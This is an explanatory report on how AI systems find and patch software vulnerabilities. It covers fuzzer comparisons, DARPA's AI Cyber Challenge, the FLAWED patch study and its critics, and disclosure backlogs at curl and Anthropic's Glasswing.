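The analysts discovered that an attack was coming, and the agent found the mistake in the code. Google did not say what the clues were, so outsiders cannot tell how much they narrowed the search. The agent's task would have been much easier if the clues pointed to one small part of SQLite than if they pointed only to SQLite as a whole.

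### Big Sleep and a fuzzer on the same code

In 2024, Big Sleep's developers thought that a fuzzer built for a particular program would probably be at least as effective as their agent. Project Zero tested this two years later in *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), which compared Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer designed for programs that run JavaScript. Google uses both on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

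Both tools look for flaws in newly added code. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines, and the first machines usually pick up a change within a few hours. Big Sleep runs once a day, reads the new changes and writes a test case for any bug it finds. Both send their results to ClusterFuzz, a Google system that sorts crashes and files reports.

Groß counted the reports from April to September 2026, and the result depended heavily on what counted:

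| Reports counted | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 441 | 316 |
| Bugs labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without known duplicates | 45 | 37 |

Big Sleep leads the first row partly because of configuration problems with little effect on security, and Fuzzilli leads the second partly because of duplicates. For example, ClusterFuzz filed one Fuzzilli crash on 11 May and closed it later that day because the test no longer made V8 crash. Groß thinks it was another symptom of a bug that a developer had just fixed. The last row counts only reports that are referred to in at least one code change, and leaves out those marked as duplicates or intended behaviour.

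By that measure the agent was slightly ahead of a fuzzer built for this kind of program. The comparison covers only one well-tested program and mostly recent code, so it is weak evidence about flaws that have been in other software for 20 years. Groß also could not compare the cost per vulnerability. Google has put some effort into making ClusterFuzz efficient, but no similar effort into Big Sleep.

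Groß estimated the overlap between Fuzzilli and Big Sleep in two ways. The first estimate, 25%, came from identifying bugs in the bug tracker that both tools had reported. This method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that Big Sleep can no longer find a bug that Fuzzilli found once a developer has fixed it. The second estimate, roughly 60%, came from dedicated experiments that tested which vulnerabilities reported since 2023 both tools could in principle discover.

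The difference matters to anyone wondering how many flaws are left. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same formula works for two bug-finding tools:

estimated total = (found by tool A × found by tool B) ÷ found by both

If the 25% is a share of all the different vulnerabilities in the last row of the table, the two tools had about 16 in common and found 66 in total. The estimated total is 45 × 37 ÷ 16, or 104, which leaves 38 that neither tool found. With an overlap of 60%, the tools had about 31 in common and found 51 in total. The estimated total is 54, which leaves three that neither found.

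These numbers are only illustrative. The 60% comes from a different set of vulnerabilities, and the formula assumes that each tool is as likely to find a flaw the other found as one the other missed. More flaws will remain than the formula predicts if both tools tend to find the easy ones, and fewer if each is good at finding what the other misses.

The tools seem to have different strengths. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), an account of Chrome's use of AI, fuzzing is still especially good at finding bugs that involve distant parts of the code or a combination of seemingly unrelated operations. A person or model reading a single change has little reason to think of such a combination.

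Fuzzers are less effective at finding flaws that need a carefully structured input, as in SQLite, or that cause no crash. One of Big Sleep's early reports on V8 described a mechanism that was meant to block unsafe settings but did not yet work properly. V8 could run normally with this fault, so a tool that watches for crashes would not detect it. Groß recommends using both fuzzing and code reading.

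### What the newer models found

Several companies reported far more discoveries in 2026. The Axios article *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries. Anthropic's researchers had tested the model in an isolated environment and given it little or no guidance on where to look.

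Results on a single, well-studied program are easier to interpret. On 27 January 2026 OpenSSL announced 12 vulnerabilities. The security company AISLE says its AI system discovered all of them, in an account quoted in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026). Three of the flaws dated from 1998 to 2000. One was older than OpenSSL and came from the program its developers had based it on.

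The most serious vulnerability was a buffer overflow in the code that reads a standard format for signed and encrypted messages. OpenSSL rated it high severity, and NIST scored it 9.8 out of 10. AISLE also says it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that received a 2025 CVE number. Fuzzers had run on this library for millions of processor hours, and experts had examined it for more than two decades. These results are strong evidence that AI can find what earlier methods missed, though AISLE does not say how many false alarms its system produced.

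In early 2026, Chrome's developers built an agent based on Gemini that searched the whole browser and found a flaw more than 13 years old. An attacker who had already taken over one of Chrome's sandboxed parts could have used the flaw to read files on the user's computer.

They then gave the agent a record of all Chrome's earlier CVEs and code changes. They also encouraged developers to write files explaining which parts of the program should trust which others. A function's code does not always show whether its input comes from a trusted part of the browser or from any website, and this often determines whether a mistake is a vulnerability.

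Chrome's developers also scan the same code several times, because a model's answers vary between scans. If a single scan has a 30% chance of finding a certain flaw, five independent scans have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding it at least once. In practice the gain is probably smaller, since a model that misses a flaw once is more likely to miss it again.

The scanning agents have such narrow permissions that they nearly fit the definition of a bounded service. They read the source code on locked-down machines without general internet access, and they cannot change the system or open files outside certain folders.

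Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first released only to selected organisations, found flaws faster than some of those organisations could fix them. A ProPublica investigation, republished in Techdirt's *bug hunting*, describes a slide from an internal Microsoft meeting in May 2026 that showed how many bugs Mythos had found in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Mythos found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in April alone, and even more in the first half of May.

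The SharePoint figures are more convincing than a developer's announcement about its own model, because they come from the company that had to fix the bugs. They still cover only the bugs Microsoft found, so readers can't tell from them how many similar flaws remain.

AI may also be changing the kind of vulnerability that people find. *AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a Google analysis in which flaws discovered by AI were more likely to allow *remote code execution*, where an attacker runs programs of their choice on someone else's machine from a distance. Models might be better at finding such flaws, but the people using them may also be asking them to look for the most dangerous ones.

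### Flaws that cause no crash

Most of the methods so far depend on a crash to confirm a finding. This works well for memory errors but not for a *logic bug*, in which a program breaks one of its own rules without doing anything that a general-purpose tool would recognise as wrong. Here is an invented example in the language Python:

```python
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount > balance:
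        return balance            # refuse, and change nothing
    return balance - amount
```

If a banking program accepts negative withdrawals, a customer with 100 in the account can withdraw −50 and end up with 150. The program does not crash or misuse memory. To detect the bug, a tool needs the rule that a withdrawal should never increase the balance, which the programmer may never have written down.

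One solution is to have a model work out the rule and turn it into a test:

```python
@given(balance=integers(min_value=0), amount=integers())
def test_withdraw(balance, amount):
    assert withdraw(balance, amount) <= balance
```

This is a *property-based test*. The Hypothesis library generates many balances and amounts, and the test fails as soon as one breaks the rule. An agent from Anthropic wrote such tests for widely used Python libraries, including NumPy and Pandas, and found hundreds of potential bugs. The researchers reviewed each one before reporting it, partly because the model can get the rule wrong. For example, if the bank allowed negative withdrawals to correct mistakes, this test would fail on a program that worked as intended.

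A model can also look for logic bugs without running the code. It can review the code and list whatever looks wrong, or it can attempt an *informal proof* that the program always obeys a certain rule. For the withdrawal function, the rule is that a withdrawal never increases the balance. If the program refuses the withdrawal, the balance stays the same, so the rule holds. Otherwise the new balance is `balance - amount`, which is no larger than the old one only if `amount` is zero or more. Nothing in the code guarantees that, so the proof fails at this step and reveals that the function can accept a negative amount.

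Writing an informal proof makes the model consider every case, including dull ones that a reviewer might skip. However, a program can't check an informal proof as it can the formal proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries. A model can overlook a gap in its argument and produce a convincing proof of something false.

Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, first testing them on bugs that people had already found and then using them to look for new ones. The simplest methods worked best. This is encouraging for small projects, because simple methods are easier to set up and need less specialised knowledge.

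The research uncovered new flaws in Apple's macOS, the Linux kernel's eBPF system, Caliptra (an open design for the part of a chip that checks whether a computer has started up with trusted software), and the Rust compiler (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*). A failed proof exposed the flaw in the Rust compiler. Rust's checks would not prevent most logic bugs, so these methods remain useful after a program has moved from C to Rust.

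### False findings and the second pass

*False positives*, findings that turn out not to be flaws, used to make AI reports almost useless to maintainers. ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), from the non-profit behind the free web-certificate service Let's Encrypt, says that most AI-written reports in 2025 were probably "slop". In 2026 the reports usually described a real bug, but were often wrong about how serious it was or whether an attacker could use it.

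Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, is less positive. *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités* (Samuel, 2026) summarises an August 2026 talk in which he said that a quarter to a third of the findings from even the best models are false. Telling them apart from real ones takes someone who knows the code very well. The two accounts are compatible, since a maintainer can receive mostly good reports and still spend a lot of time on the bad ones.

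Companies that build these models tend to publish figures about the findings they have confirmed. Anthropic said that security contractors had checked 198 of Mythos's severity ratings and agreed with 89% of them. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that this leaves out how often the model flagged sound code. Independent tests of similar models found that the ones that detect nearly every real bug also report convincing but imaginary flaws in patched code.

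Models also classify some vulnerable code as safe. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes image-processing code that checks whether two colour formats match before copying data. One special value makes the check succeed without fully comparing the formats, so a file containing that value can cause a memory error. A model reading the code may miss this flaw because the check looks sound.

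The best filter is a test that makes the program fail. It does not depend on anyone's opinion, and a maintainer can repeat it in minutes. But the test may use the program in a way that no attacker could, which is why FuzzingBrain requires tests to start from public functions.

Where no such test is available, a second model can review the finding. Chrome's developers use a "critic" agent that starts in a separate context, without the first agent's reasoning. It reads the files where developers have explained what each part of the program should trust, and can then reject a finding that depends on an attacker controlling something only Chrome can change.

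A second pass can filter out false findings, but it can also discard real ones. Suppose a first pass produces 100 findings, of which 70 are real and 30 false, and a critic rejects 80% of the false ones and 10% of the real ones. Maintainers then receive 63 real findings and 6 false ones, so the false share falls from 30% to 9%, but the critic has also rejected seven real flaws.

The benefit also depends on the critic making different mistakes from the first agent. If they are the same model, both may accept the colour-format check for the same reason. Running the program or using a different model gives more independent evidence than asking the same model again.

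False positives also become a larger share of the findings as the code improves. If developers fix those 63 flaws and scan the program again, the first pass can find at most the seven remaining real flaws. It might well repeat all 30 of its earlier mistakes, in which case at least four out of five findings would be false. A team that scans its code every day therefore needs to record the findings it rejects.

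Chrome has automated much of this sorting. Its system removes spam, duplicates and reports that do not clearly describe a vulnerability. If a remaining report includes a test, the system runs it on the affected versions of the browser. A person used to spend 5 to 30 minutes on each report, sometimes longer. Google estimates that the system saves its developers hundreds of hours a month.

Linux developers filter out false findings more simply, by asking for a patch with the report. To write one, the reporter has to find the exact lines that are wrong and decide what they should do instead. This exposes many false findings, because there is nothing to correct. But a language model can write a plausible patch for a flaw that does not exist, and a maintainer then has to check both the finding and the patch.

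## How AI writes patches and how many of them are correct

### The repair loop

An automatic repair system usually begins with an input that makes the program fail. From there it does much what a human developer would do, which Meta (2025) divides into analysing the crash, finding its cause, changing the code and checking the fix. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared seven such systems and found that all of them ran some version of this loop:

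1. *Reproduce the flaw.* The system runs the program on the triggering input, with a sanitizer switched on, and records where it fails.
2. *Locate the cause.* A program may crash a long way from the mistake. The model reads the crash report, searches the code and forms a theory about what went wrong.
3. *Draft a change.* The model rewrites the lines it thinks are at fault.
4. *Rebuild the program.* If the new code does not compile, the model gets the error messages and tries again. Building can be slow. With one flaw in Wireshark, a network tool of 4.9 million lines, the build used up most of the 30 minutes that a system allowed for each repair.
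5. *Rerun the triggering input and the project's tests.* The input should now do no harm, and the tests should still pass. If either check fails, the model sees the result and goes back to an earlier step.
6. *Review the patch.* A maintainer decides whether to accept it. Three of the seven systems first asked a model to judge the patch, and two fuzzed the repaired program for a few minutes.

Three of the systems could also draft a patch for a flaw they had not managed to trigger. In that case they had no failing input to rerun in step 5, which makes a wrong patch much harder to spot.

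### Patches that stop the crash but are wrong

Here is an invented program that stores a user's name:

```c
struct account {
  char name[16];
  char locked;      // 1 means the user may not log in
};

void set_name(struct account *a, const char *text) {
  strcpy(a->name, text);    // copies without checking the length
}
```

A fuzzer discovers that a name of 40 letters crashes the program. Allowing for the end marker, the longest name that fits has 15 letters. A model might propose any of the following four patches. The last three columns show what happens to names of different lengths:

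| Patch | 40 letters | 16 letters | 11 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add `if (strlen(text) > 16) return;` | Refused | Overflows by one byte | Accepted |
| Add `if (strlen(text) > 8) return;` | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Use `strncpy(a->name, text, 16);` instead | Cut short, no end marker | No end marker | Accepted |
| Add `if (strlen(text) >= 16) return;` | Refused | Refused | Accepted |

The first patch blocks the known exploit but leaves the flaw. A name of exactly 16 letters still passes the check, and its end marker, a zero, overwrites `locked`, so a suspended user can get back in by choosing a name of that length.

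The second patch removes the vulnerability but breaks a feature, because users called Bartholomew can no longer enter their names. The third patch stops the overflow but adds a new flaw. `strncpy` copies at most 16 bytes and leaves out the end marker if the text is that long or longer. When the program later prints such a name, it reads on into neighbouring memory and may reveal what is there.

All four patches stop the original crash, but only the fourth is correct. If the project's tests use only short names such as "Ann", all four also pass the tests. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* that benchmark scores for patching tools often don't reflect the difference between a correct patch and one that only passes these checks.

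### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public trial of automatic repair so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, the DARPA competition that Team Atlanta won. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in real open-source programs written in C and Java. They based most of these on old flaws but wrote them afresh, so that the answers could not have been in the models' training data. They also supplied fuzz targets, so the systems did not have to write their own, which is one of the harder parts of the job.

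A patch earned up to six points and a triggering input up to two. Both were worth less the later a team submitted them, falling to half at the deadline. The organisers tested every patch against every team's triggering inputs, so a patch that blocked only one input was likely to fail. Teams also lost points for wrong submissions. The security company Theori lost 16.3 points in penalties and finished third, 8.7 points behind another company, Trail of Bits.

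The table combines figures from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) with semifinal figures from the programme manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*:

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 of 59 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 of 59 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
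| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The 68% is a share of all the planted flaws, although DARPA at one point describes it as a share of the flaws the systems identified. The systems patched 80% of the 54 flaws they found.

Of the 18 real flaws, meaning those that nobody had planted, the teams patched 11, all in Java programs. They patched none of the six in C. Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the competition's database, count 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

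DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per competition task. Carney's slides define this as the cost of any successful submission, which could be a triggering input, a patch, a verdict on somebody else's bug report, or a bundle linking these together, so it is not the average cost of a patch. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws (43 planted and 11 real) that at least one team patched. That figure includes the search for the flaws and a lot of duplicated work, since seven systems examined the same programs, so a single system would probably cost less per repair.

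The final also tested whether the systems could keep running. Two of the leading systems stopped working partway through, and Team Atlanta gained most of its lead after that. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied only basic techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three.

All seven teams agreed to release their systems as open source, and DARPA and its partner agency ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to teams that used the systems on important software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and had earned $830,000 of this money, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to take an interest. A Theori researcher said the company had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators thought their own staff were enough,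 and others could not get permission. The systems also suit small projects poorly, because the teams designed them for large cloud clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per program.

### Mistakes that automatic checks missed

The competition's scoring relied on automatic tests. To see what such tests miss, Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler patching agents the 63 planted flaws and the inputs that trigger them. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One was Claude Code, a general coding agent, and the other was a small agent specialised in security patches. Two reviewers then read every patch that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests.

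Claude Code produced patches that passed all the automatic checks for 53 of the flaws, but the reviewers rejected the patches for 20 of those flaws (38%). The specialised agent's patches passed the checks for 57 flaws, and the reviewers rejected the patches for 26 of them (46%).

Many of the rejected patches resemble the invented ones. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, the agents often limited the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. One patch was meant to stop an archive from writing files outside its folder, but it rewrote the links inside the archive when it should only have checked them. Another stopped a crash by removing a line that frees memory, which made the program use more and more memory. Some mistakes came from not knowing the subject. For example, several patches relied on the length given in a network message without checking it, the same mistake as in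 Heartbleed.

The finalists' own systems were mostly more accurate, but they varied widely. About 84% of Team Atlanta's patches and 79% of Trail of Bits's were correct, compared with 32% of Theori's and 23% of FuzzingBrain's. Shellphish reached 100%, perhaps partly because it fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting. It also patched fewer flaws than the leaders, and those flaws may have been easier to fix.

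Newer models do better on the same test. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports that the best combinations of model and agent correctly patched about 45 of the 63 flaws in early 2026, up from 33 for Claude Code with the older model. About 80% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were correct, up from 62%, so reviewers still have to catch the roughly one in five that are wrong.

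A similar gap exists outside security. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the tests in a well-known benchmark of ordinary programming problems. The agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would, so the result is stronger evidence against relying on tests than it is of limits on what the models can do.

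Google DeepMind's CodeMender, an agent announced in October 2025, tries to catch such mistakes before a maintainer sees them. It fuzzes the patched program and compares its behaviour with the original's. A separate model checks the differences for unintended changes, and the agent revises the patch if the model finds any. At the time of the announcement, Google DeepMind researchers still reviewed every patch before submitting it, and open-source projects had accepted 72 fixes in six months. The company did not say how many patches were rejected, so the 72 fixes do not show how often CodeMender's patches are correct.

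### The FLAWED study

In August 2026 the password-manager company 1Password published much worse results for complex vulnerabilities. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two models on six serious flaws in well-known software, including Chrome, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. FLAWED stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects".

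The sample includes only flaws that became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, because a model may remember the fix for an older one. The official fix also had to involve several files, functions or routes through the code, which makes these flaws much harder to fix than the average reported bug.

The models were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each model worked on each flaw under three sets of conditions, from a single attempt to free exploration, and with nine prompts, some of which contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. Repeating each combination 20 times produced 6,480 patches. The team excluded 400 of them because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

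1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the remaining 6,080, and TechRadar's *Shock horror* breaks down the failures:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw | 49.3% |
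| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw and added a new one | 2.2% |

The last three rows make up the 53.9% that most news reports quoted, apart from rounding.

Even some of the patches in the first two rows were fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, an attacker could send text that the program would run as code. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the text, but an attacker may find another way to write the same command. The right solution is to replace the component that runs the code with a restricted one. More than a third of the patches that counted as fixes had this type of weakness.

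An attempt cost $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude. At a 26% success rate, a team would need about four attempts for each good patch, or roughly $10 of model use. Working out which of the four is good costs more. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that a person who understands a complex flaw well enough to judge a patch could often have written one.

### The criticism

Trail of Bits replied on 15 September 2026 with an article that called the benchmark misleading. It objected, according to Wheeler's summary in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, that some prompts instructed the models to apply the wrong fix, that others forbade testing, and that the models ran at their default reasoning settings when higher ones were available. Trail of Bits reviewed the patches and found that 2,634 of 3,067 (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the task.

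Both sides had something at stake. 1Password was launching a research unit with this paper, which criticised two patches from Patch the Planet, an OpenAI project to repair open-source software. In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) points out that Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in that project, and that everyone who wrote the paper had come to 1Password from Trail of Bits. Hussain, who also used to work at Trail of Bits, found arithmetic errors in the paper and thought it ignored relevant earlier research, such as Meta's benchmark for AI patches.

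The complaint about the prompts is partly fair. An average over good and bad prompts depends on how many of each the researchers include. But bug reports often contain wrong guesses about the cause, so it is useful to know how models cope with them. According to 1Password, 31% of patches were fully correct with accurate guidance and 15% with wrong guidance. A critical article, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, quotes 65.0% from the August paper as the fix rate with correct guidance. It is unclear why this is so much higher than 1Password's 31%, but in both versions wrong guidance makes the results much worse.

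Another problem is that the two models graded their own patches and each other's, and the researchers averaged the grades. flyingpenguin notes that these grades agreed with the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time.

The models sometimes missed a new flaw. The kernel developers' first fix for the Linux vulnerability contained a small counting error, which they corrected in the next change. In the study, 248 AI patches had the same error, and the graders caught it in 24. Counting the other 224 would raise the share of patches that added a flaw from 4.5% to about 8%. On the Chrome vulnerability, about 40% of the patches that took the right general approach moved the flaw to another part of the code, and the graders marked many of those as correct.

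The 26.0% may be too high because of these grading errors, but it may also understate what the models could do because of the misleading prompts and the limits on testing. People also get complex fixes wrong, as the kernel example shows. The study cannot show whether the models did worse than people, because nobody gave human developers the same six flaws under the same conditions.

1Password has since revised its account of the study. The paper's later title refers only to "complex, novel vulnerabilities" (山下, 2026, *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*).

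### Why 26% and 86% can both be true

Trail of Bits counted patches that blocked one exploit, while 1Password counted patches that removed the flaw and left the program's behaviour intact. All four patches to the invented `set_name` function block the 40-letter exploit, so the success rate is 100% by Trail of Bits' measure. Only one of the four is correct, so the rate is 25% by 1Password's measure.

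Of the 3,067 patches that Trail of Bits counted, 86% blocked the supplied exploit. A correct patch must block the exploit, so at most 86% of the patches were correct. Wheeler notes that Trail of Bits acknowledges in its review that this figure greatly overstates the share of full repairs.

The most comparable figure from 1Password is the 48% of patches that removed the original flaw, whatever else they did. This is the sum of the two kinds of fix in the table and the 2.3% that introduced a new flaw. If both figures applied to the same patches, 38% of the patches would have stopped the known exploit while leaving another way in. They do not quite apply to the same patches, since Trail of Bits counted only about half as many, and the grades are unreliable. Still, one would expect a gap of this kind when several routes lead to a flaw and the model has seen an exploit for only one.

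A third study, PatchBench, is a better guide to ordinary flaws in C and C++. It was published in September 2026 and has 213 tasks. Its developers took steps to stop models from relying on remembered fixes, and checked whether each patch removed the whole flaw and kept the program working. By Wheeler's account, AI systems succeeded roughly half the time. The best agent solved 59% of the tasks, but at least one agent solved 146 of them (69%), so trying several agents can help if the team has a reliable way to pick the right patch. No agent solved the remaining 67 tasks.

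AI agents repaired a smaller share of flaws as the flaws got harder. In early 2026, they repaired up to 71% of the competition's planted flaws, many of which needed only a standard fix such as adding a missing length check. They repaired about half of the flaws in PatchBench and perhaps a quarter to a third of 1Password's complex cases. An owner can use AI patches for small, local mistakes with some confidence, but most first attempts to fix a flaw that spans several files will probably be wrong.

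### Advice for people who use AI patches

In October 2026, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, published a guide for developers that takes the dispute into account. Wheeler, its lead author, advises them not to assume that AI can fix every vulnerability. AI is especially good at fixes confined to one line or a few neighbouring lines, once somebody has identified what needs fixing. It is weakest where the fix depends on how a particular program works.

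OpenSSF (2026) recommends that projects never accept an AI patch without running automated tests and having a person review it. Anthropic similarly advised 1Password to use checks that run the program, since reading the code is not enough, and to have experts make the final decision for now.

The choice of checks matters as much as running them. The competition's organisers tested each patch against every triggering input they had. Meta's benchmark goes further by fuzzing the patched program and comparing its behaviour with that of a known good fix. An incorrect patch is much less likely to pass either of these checks by chance than to pass a test against a single exploit.

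OpenSSF also suggests adding a permanent test for each repaired flaw, so that a later change cannot reintroduce it unnoticed. For `set_name`, testing only the 40-letter name from the original report would be a poor choice, because all four patches pass that test. Names of 15 and 16 letters would be better, because the program should store the first correctly and refuse the second, and only the fourth patch does both.

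## How a reported flaw becomes an installed fix

A correct patch protects nobody until someone installs it. A finding has to pass through several stages first, and curl is a good example because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes openly about the work. curl is a free program and C library for transferring data over the internet. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, explained how the team handled a report. Together with the steps before and after, the route looks like this:

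1. *Confirmation.* The finder checks that the flaw is real, ideally with an input that triggers it.
2. *Private report.* The finder tells the maintainers but not the public. At curl, someone usually replied within an hour.
3. *Review.* A team of seven decided whether the report described a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or nothing at all. This took from a few hours to several days, and they dismissed most reports.
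4. *Fix.* If the flaw was of low or medium severity, the team put the fix into curl's public code without mentioning security. They held back the fix for a more serious flaw until about 48 hours before the next release.
5. *Release.* curl normally brings out a new version every eight weeks, so a finished fix could wait up to 56 days. The team published a description of the flaw on the same day.
6. *Copying into older versions.* Linux distributions, which package programs for their users, often keep an older version of a program and add only the security fixes. This is called *backporting*. curl gave them about a week's notice.
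7. *Installation.* Administrators, device makers or automatic updates put the new version on each machine.

In September 2025 curl received three or four reports a week. A year later it had received hundreds within a few months, all written with some help from AI. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) describes the main developers as overloaded and announces a change to the second stage. Since 26 October 2026, people have had to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them.

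The team can also bring a release forward. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl 8.23.0 would come out on 14 October, a few weeks early, because of one serious flaw. The release also fixed 21 less serious ones.

### Why a backlog grows

Reports pile up whenever they arrive faster than the slowest stage can deal with them. OpenSSL's developers used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month, and by August 2026 they were getting about 70, according to Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Suppose, for illustration, that they can review 40 a month. Then:

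backlog = (reports arriving per month − reports reviewed per month) × months

waiting time = backlog ÷ reports reviewed per month

A team that can handle 40 reports a month has no backlog if it receives nine. If it receives 70 a month, the backlog grows by 30 a month and reaches 180 after half a year, so a new report then waits four and a half months. If better AI tools double the number of reports to 140 a month, the backlog grows by 100 a month.

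Speeding up any other stage does not shorten this queue, so an AI system that drafts a patch in a minute does not help with a report that nobody has read. The developers need more reviewers or fewer reports that waste their time. If half of the 70 reports were duplicates and someone else removed them first, the team could keep up with the remaining 35.

In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws.

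### Project Glasswing and its ledger

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has built up a backlog that outsiders can partly see. Anthropic launched the project on 7 April 2026 to let selected organisations search important software for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts twelve partners at launch and about 150 more organisations later. It says the project found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in its first month.

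Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software for flaws, and it publishes the totals on a web dashboard. A suspected flaw starts as a *candidate* and can reach the maintainers in two ways. One of six outside security firms may reproduce it, judge how serious it is and write a report. Otherwise Anthropic sends it directly, without that check, for example when maintainers have asked for every candidate.

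By 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 of them. Maintainers had received 1,862 reviewed reports and 3,225 unreviewed ones, so roughly 4,100 confirmed findings had not gone out as reviewed reports. Some were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says it has yet to report many real bugs because it lacks the capacity.

A *ledger* next to the dashboard has an entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. At first an entry shows only a date and a *hash*, a code computed from the text of the finding. Nobody can work out the text from the code, but even a small change to the text would produce a different code. Anthropic can therefore list a flaw without revealing it to attackers, and outsiders can later check that the published details match. The entry names the affected project only at the end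 of the *disclosure window*, the time maintainers have before Anthropic makes the details public.

### VulnCheck's count

On 9 November, VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, published *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. By the same count, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes since September.

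These numbers come from Anthropic's own pages, but they describe different stages and cannot be added together. The 37,966 are candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw before any review. Maintainers cannot fix a flaw that nobody has told them about, so the 5,087 findings Anthropic has reported are a fairer basis for judging how many they fix. The 7,349 are ledger entries, and the affected program is still hidden in most of them.

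The figure of 217 fixes is probably too low. It comes from the ledger, while the dashboard of the same date lists 629 flaws that maintainers have patched. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard in early September. By 2 November, the ledger count had risen by 15 and the dashboard count by 208. The ledger may lag because Anthropic withholds a finding's details for a while after the patch. VulnCheck itself has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, which also suggests that 217 is too low.

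VulnCheck also points to an increase in duplicates, from 2 to 1,654. (Its table has 1,670, but only 1,654 fits the ledger's total.) Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. Garrity, who wrote both articles, instead takes the increase as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. The September article has better evidence for that concern, since it identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. More than a fifth of the ledger's entries were duplicates, which suggests that the 37,966 candidates contain far fewer than 37,966 different bugs.

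The dashboard and ledger cover only open-source software. They leave out any fix Microsoft makes to a flaw that Mythos found in SharePoint, as well as Anthropic's repairs to its own systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports the company's figure for those repairs, but "security issues" is a broad term and outsiders cannot check the number. Glasswing has therefore led to more fixes than either public count shows, though outsiders cannot tell how many more.

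Even by Anthropic's own figures, the backlog is large and growing. The table adds earlier totals from VulnCheck, Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). VulnCheck's September figures seem to come from Anthropic's 26 August update.

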